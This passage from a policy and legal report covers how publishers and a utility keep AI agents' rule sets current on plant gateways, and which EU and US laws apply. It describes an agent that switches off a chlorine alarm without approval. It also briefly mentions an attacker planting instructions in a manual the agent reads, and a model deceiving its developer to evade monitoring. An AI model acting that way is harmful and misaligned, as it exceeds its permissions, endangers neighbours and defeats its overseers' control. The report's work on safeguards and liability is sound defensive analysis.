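| None | Up to 35 days | Up to 75 days |
| Switching off monitoring, changing alarm limits and deleting files | After 35 days | After 75 days |
| Making any other change without approval from someone at the plant | After 65 days | After 105 days |
| Everything except reading, writing reports and the actions in *N* | After 95 days | After 135 days |

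For a gateway that synchronises monthly, the three stages roughly correspond to one, two and three missed synchronisations. Each stage also triggers an alert, which appears on a local screen if there is no connection. Two of the utility's authorised staff can extend a stage by 30 days if they give a written reason, so the publisher cannot remove an agent's powers just by no longer sending updates.

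In the alarm case, the publisher would stop confirming the permission to switch off monitoring on the day it received the log. The permission would then lapse within 35 days on every monthly gateway, even if the new rule never arrived. A gateway that synchronised just before the release would be due to receive the update by day 38, three days after that limit. On the hand-updated gateways, the new rule should arrive by day 60, and the permission would lapse by day 75 if the visits ran late. The danger could therefore remain unaddressed for at most 35 days on the monthly gateways and 75 days on the hand-updated ones, not counting days when a gateway was off and its clock stopped.

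Until those limits, the 400 gateways could take at most nine million actions under the old rules:

(300 × 500 × 35) + (100 × 500 × 75) = 9,000,000

If one action in ten million switches off monitoring, as in the earlier example, that means about 0.9 silenced alarms. The real number should be lower, because most gateways would get the rule sooner and the utility has already removed the agents' access where it could.

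The limits work this well only because somebody had already listed monitoring as a risky permission. If nobody had thought a permission risky, a danger in it could last until the second stage, at 65 or 105 days, or until the third if the people approving requests did not recognise the danger. A danger in one of the necessary actions would remain until an update arrived, so the list of necessary actions should be short.

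More frequent visits would tighten the limits for isolated gateways. However, at €200 per visit, visiting 100 gateways every 60 days costs about €122,000 a year, and halving the interval would double that. Removing permission to switch off monitoring from the agents on these gateways would close this gap completely there. It would cost about €36,500 a year, at the earlier figure of €1 per gateway per day in extra work for technicians. The utility should probably do that and keep the 60-day visits.

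## What the law requires of suppliers and operators

No law sets a maximum age for an AI agent's rules, so the utility chose the limits in its timetable itself. Several laws cover other parts of the update process and place most of the duties on suppliers. The broadest is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, and its Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm. UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest AI models.

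| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturer | Learning of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: updates and support | Manufacturer | Putting a product on the EU market | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as water supply | Provider (the supplier) and deployer (the operator) | Supplying or using the system | 2 December 2027 |
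| AI Act: AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Provider and deployer | Supplying or using the system | 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle maker | Seeking approval for a vehicle type, then each update | In the EU, July 2022 for new types and July 2024 for all new vehicles |
| SB 53: reporting | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act: reporting | Large developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 1 January 2027 |
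| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | A defective product harms a person | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. It covers industrial gateways, laptops and ordinary hospital computers.

### Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

A manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge, though a business customer can agree to different terms for a product made specially for it. The support period must be at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time, and should be longer for industrial equipment that stays in service longer. Buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy.

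Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. This helps a plant that has fallen behind on updates, but it also makes old rule sets with valid signatures easy to find. The Act also requires a way to reset a product to its original state. A gateway therefore needs to keep its sequence number through a reset to stay protected against rollback attacks.

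Where automatic updates are appropriate, the manufacturer must switch them on by default, tell users about new updates, and let them postpone updates or turn off automatic installation. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exempt products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A laptop assistant would therefore usually install new protections automatically, while updates to the utility's gateways could be held until two staff members sign them. The Act does not require either owner to install updates.

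Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. A publisher could not normally make the utility accept a new parts-ordering tool to get the alarm fix. As an exception, a manufacturer that has substantially changed its software may fix only the latest version, provided that users can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or other software. If the latest mediator needed a newer computer, the publisher would have to keep fixing the old mediator.

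These duties cover products put on the market from 11 December 2027, and older products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The test applies to each unit, so a gateway bought in 2028 could carry a legal right to updates even if an identical one bought in 2026 does not. The utility has to rely mainly on its contract for its present gateways.

A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A security update that reduces risk without changing that purpose normally does not count, but a new feature that gives attackers another way in may. The European Commission published guidance on this in July 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, a substantial modification to an older product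 brings only the changed part under the Act, and minor updates do not automatically restart the five-year support period.

### Whether the alarm rule is a security update

The Act does not define "security update", but it requires such updates in connection with vulnerabilities, which are flaws that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". The alarm case, however, did not involve an attack.

The gap in the rules is a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it, for example by hiding an instruction to silence the alarm in a manual that the agent reads. The new rule is then a security update. It doesn't matter that a technician found the gap by accident, because the Act describes an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use in practice. There is a reasonable argument that the gap is not a vulnerability, since the Act leaves safety risks outside cybersecurity to other laws,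 but a gap that an attacker could exploit is also a cybersecurity risk.

Most rules against dangerous behaviour would probably qualify on this reading, because an attacker can plant instructions in almost any outside text. The argument fails for an agent that reads only trusted sensor data and takes requests only from staff, so a rule that prevents accidents with such an agent may fall outside the Act. General product safety law would cover the remaining risk in a consumer product, but an industrial operator might have only its contract or the rules for its type of equipment to rely on.

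No court has decided the question. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the July guidance, notes that the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act later. Until then, a publisher could record for each new rule whether an attacker could cause the behaviour it addresses. In either case, the publisher could promise in the contract to deliver the rule separately and free of charge.

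### Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty also covers older products. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. For an incident, it is due a month after the fuller notice. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

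A manufacturer may find it hard to prove when the reporting period started. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that the period starts once an initial assessment gives a reasonable degree of certainty. The official reporting platform does not yet record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so the manufacturer has to keep its own evidence.

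The silenced alarm is not an actively exploited vulnerability, because that requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw. It might be a severe incident, a category that includes events that damage a product's ability to protect important functions. The early warning must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that some severe incidents are not malicious. However, the recitals describe severe incidents as problems in the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code in its update channel. The publisher can avoid this uncertainty by reporting voluntarily, and under the Act a report does not in itself increase the reporter's liability.

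### Open-source mediators

The Cyber Resilience Act places a manufacturer's duties on a company that charges for a mediator, but not on a developer who publishes the same software for free and makes no money from it. Orrick reports that a company with both a paid version and a nearly identical free one has only a "steward's" duties for the free one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities if they help develop the software, but authorities cannot fine them.

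A gateway maker that builds a free mediator into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. It has to check the mediator for security problems, report any it finds to the maintainers and share its fixes with them where appropriate. If the utility downloads the free mediator itself, it may have nobody to demand an update from.

Some commercial mediators may face stricter checks. The Act requires an outside body to assess firewalls and container runtimes, which run software in isolated environments, and a sandbox product like OpenShell could count as a container runtime. If that body has certified a design, the manufacturer needs additional approval for changes that may affect its compliance. Redesigning the mediator could require this approval, though adding a routine prohibition probably would not.

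### Whether AI attackers break the Act's assumptions

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents that find and exploit flaws have already made much of the Cyber Resilience Act obsolete. The July paper identifies four assumptions behind the law:

- Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
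- Exploitation is rare and distinct enough to detect and report.
- Manufacturers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can still work when the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can prioritize among a larger number of flaws. Failure of the other three is more serious, because a product could pass every check and become easy to attack a week later without anyone having changed it.

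Among 3,549 records of exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. But the records cover fewer than 1% of all published vulnerabilities, because most are not known to have been exploited. About 42% of the exploited vulnerabilities still had no exploit a day after disclosure, so fast updates are still useful. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that most of the fall in exploitation time came before AI agents could exploit vulnerabilities.

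The paper's claim about reporting is weaker. It predicts that constant automated attacks will make "active exploitation" meaningless as a trigger for reporting, but the Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in somebody's system, so probing alone does not count.

The strongest argument concerns what a manufacturer can know. The paper cites 2025 benchmarks on which agents succeeded with 13% to 20% of real vulnerabilities, and agents have improved a great deal since. A flaw that nobody knew about on the day of sale may soon be easy to find. Manufacturers can search with the same tools, but they have to find the flaw before attackers do.

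The Act has some ways to respond to attackers' growing abilities, although the paper concludes that it has none. Manufacturers must update their risk assessments during the support period and correct a product immediately if they have reason to believe it no longer complies. Orrick reports that they must also review their tests in light of new threats and cannot just repeat the old ones. Under Article 57, authorities can order action on a product that complies with the Act but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's health or safety. An outside body that has certified a design must follow changes in the state of the art and decide whether they call for further investigation. The paper's table of the Act's mechanisms omits both Article 57 and the certifying body's duty.

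These provisions have limits. Many manufacturers assess their own products with no outside check, and Article 57 depends on an authority noticing the danger. The paper is right that a new type of attack does not automatically reopen an assessment. Nor does a change in an agent's surroundings automatically prompt a new assessment of its rule set.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes using AI agents for continuous defence. In tests, such a defender cut the share of goals that attackers achieved from 79% to 14% on one robot and from 75% to 8% on another. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, makes the defender, so independent tests would be valuable. A defender with continuous power over a machine's protections would need the same limits as any other publisher, and Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that attackers could target it.

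### When changing a control makes an operator the provider

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This category could well include an agent that manages chlorine alarms, though probably not one that drafts maintenance reports. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as these, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

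Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An operator becomes a system's provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose.

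| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The publisher adds an approval rule of a kind it described in the first assessment | No new assessment |
| The publisher lets the agent set chlorine doses, which it had not planned | New assessment by the publisher |
| The utility adds its own ban on switching off monitoring | Probably no new assessment, especially if the publisher planned for local restrictions |
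| The utility removes human approval for dangerous commands | Possibly a new assessment, with the utility as provider |
| The utility puts a general office agent in charge of chlorine alarms | The utility probably becomes the provider |
| The utility declines an update | No modification, but possibly a breach of the instructions for use |

These results assume that the agent is high-risk before or after the change. They are also uncertain in borderline cases. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

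A utility that became a provider would need a risk-management system, technical documents and a conformity assessment, although the original provider would usually have to supply information. These duties would apply even if the utility kept the modified system in-house. The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient, because someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market. The utility could therefore write rules for its own gateways without becoming a manufacturer under that law, but might become one if it supplied its modified version to other utilities.

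The publisher can remove much of the uncertainty by describing permitted local changes in its first assessment, as the FDA lets device makers plan changes in advance. For example, the description could allow operators to add restrictions that don't block any necessary action. Otherwise, two engineers who write an emergency rule might need legal advice before installing it.

### What vehicle makers already have to do

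UN Regulation 156 is the most developed legal model for updating software on machines that other people own. It requires a vehicle maker to have a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. An approval authority or its technical service audits the system, and the resulting certificate is valid for up to three years.

For each update, the maker must identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects safety or any characteristic the authorities approved. If it affects an approved characteristic, the maker may need an extended or new approval before releasing the update.

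The regulation also uses software identification numbers. A number such as R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under UN Regulation 79, which covers steering. The number changes when a software update requires an extended or new approval, so it can stay the same when the maker updates the music player. An inspector can read it through a standard port. An agent's rule set could have similar numbers for chlorine alarms and pump restarts. They would be more informative than "version 43", which does not show whether the rules for either have changed.

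An over-the-air update can start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. If updating while driving could be dangerous, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update is finished. An update that needs a skilled person, for example to recalibrate a sensor, can proceed only when that person is present or in control of the process.

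Before an update, the maker must tell the user the update's purpose, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the maker must tell the user whether the update succeeded. The regulation does not give users a general right to refuse updates, so it is a better model for safe installation than for dividing power between a publisher and an operator. Its approval process would also be slow for rules that change every week, unless it covered only the few rules that protect essential functions.

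### Reporting by large AI developers in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Both laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

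The silenced alarm would probably not count under SB 53 as things stand. The law covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, and nobody has been hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A small firm that writes rules for pumping stations would not normally be a frontier developer.

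Neither law imposes a general duty to send safety updates to local agents or requires operators to install them. Some US operators have duties under sector rules, such as those for medical devices or the electricity grid, but a laptop's owner usually has none.

### If the utility declines the update and someone is hurt

Suppose that the plant with chlorine tanks refuses the alarm rule. Its agent then silences the chlorine alarm, and a leak injures a neighbour.

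The utility would be the party most likely to be held liable for the harm, because it ran the agent, knew about the danger and chose to keep the old rule. In the EU, each country's negligence law would determine whether that choice was reasonable, since the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. The plant's written refusal would be important evidence. It would help the utility's case if it showed that the plant had equivalent protection, but would hurt the case if the only reason for refusing was inconvenience at night.

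The publisher could be liable as well. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable if a product becomes unsafe because it lacks a necessary update within the maker's control. The directive's recitals make an exception where the owner did not install a safety update that the maker supplied, so the publisher would have a good defense against a claim that it failed to provide the new rule.

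The neighbour could argue instead that the old rule set was defective from the start, because it let an agent switch off a chlorine alarm without approval. The utility's refusal would not defeat that claim, since the directive does not reduce a maker's liability to an injured person when someone else's conduct contributed to the harm. The publisher might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to make for a product sold after December 2025, when CISA and its partners warned about AI bypassing safety processes.

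Several points remain unsettled:

- **Control over installation.** The utility's arrangement lets the publisher impose an emergency ban for 72 hours without consent. A court might decide that the publisher should have used this power, in which case the power to push updates would bring more liability with it.
- **Separate suppliers.** If different companies made the model, the gateway and the rule set, they may dispute which product was defective. An injured person can claim against more than one of them.
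- **Older products.** The new directive does not cover products put on the market on or before 9 December 2026. Under the previous rules, it is less clear whether software supplied on its own is a product.
- **The operator's own losses.** The directive compensates people, so the utility would have to recover the cost of a damaged pump under its contract or other national law.

In the United States, state law would govern the neighbour's claim. The neighbour could sue the utility for negligence for the same reasons as in Europe, though some publicly owned utilities have partial immunity. A defective-product claim against the publisher would be less predictable, because courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The utility and the publisher can agree by contract which of them finally pays, but the contract does not bind the neighbour.
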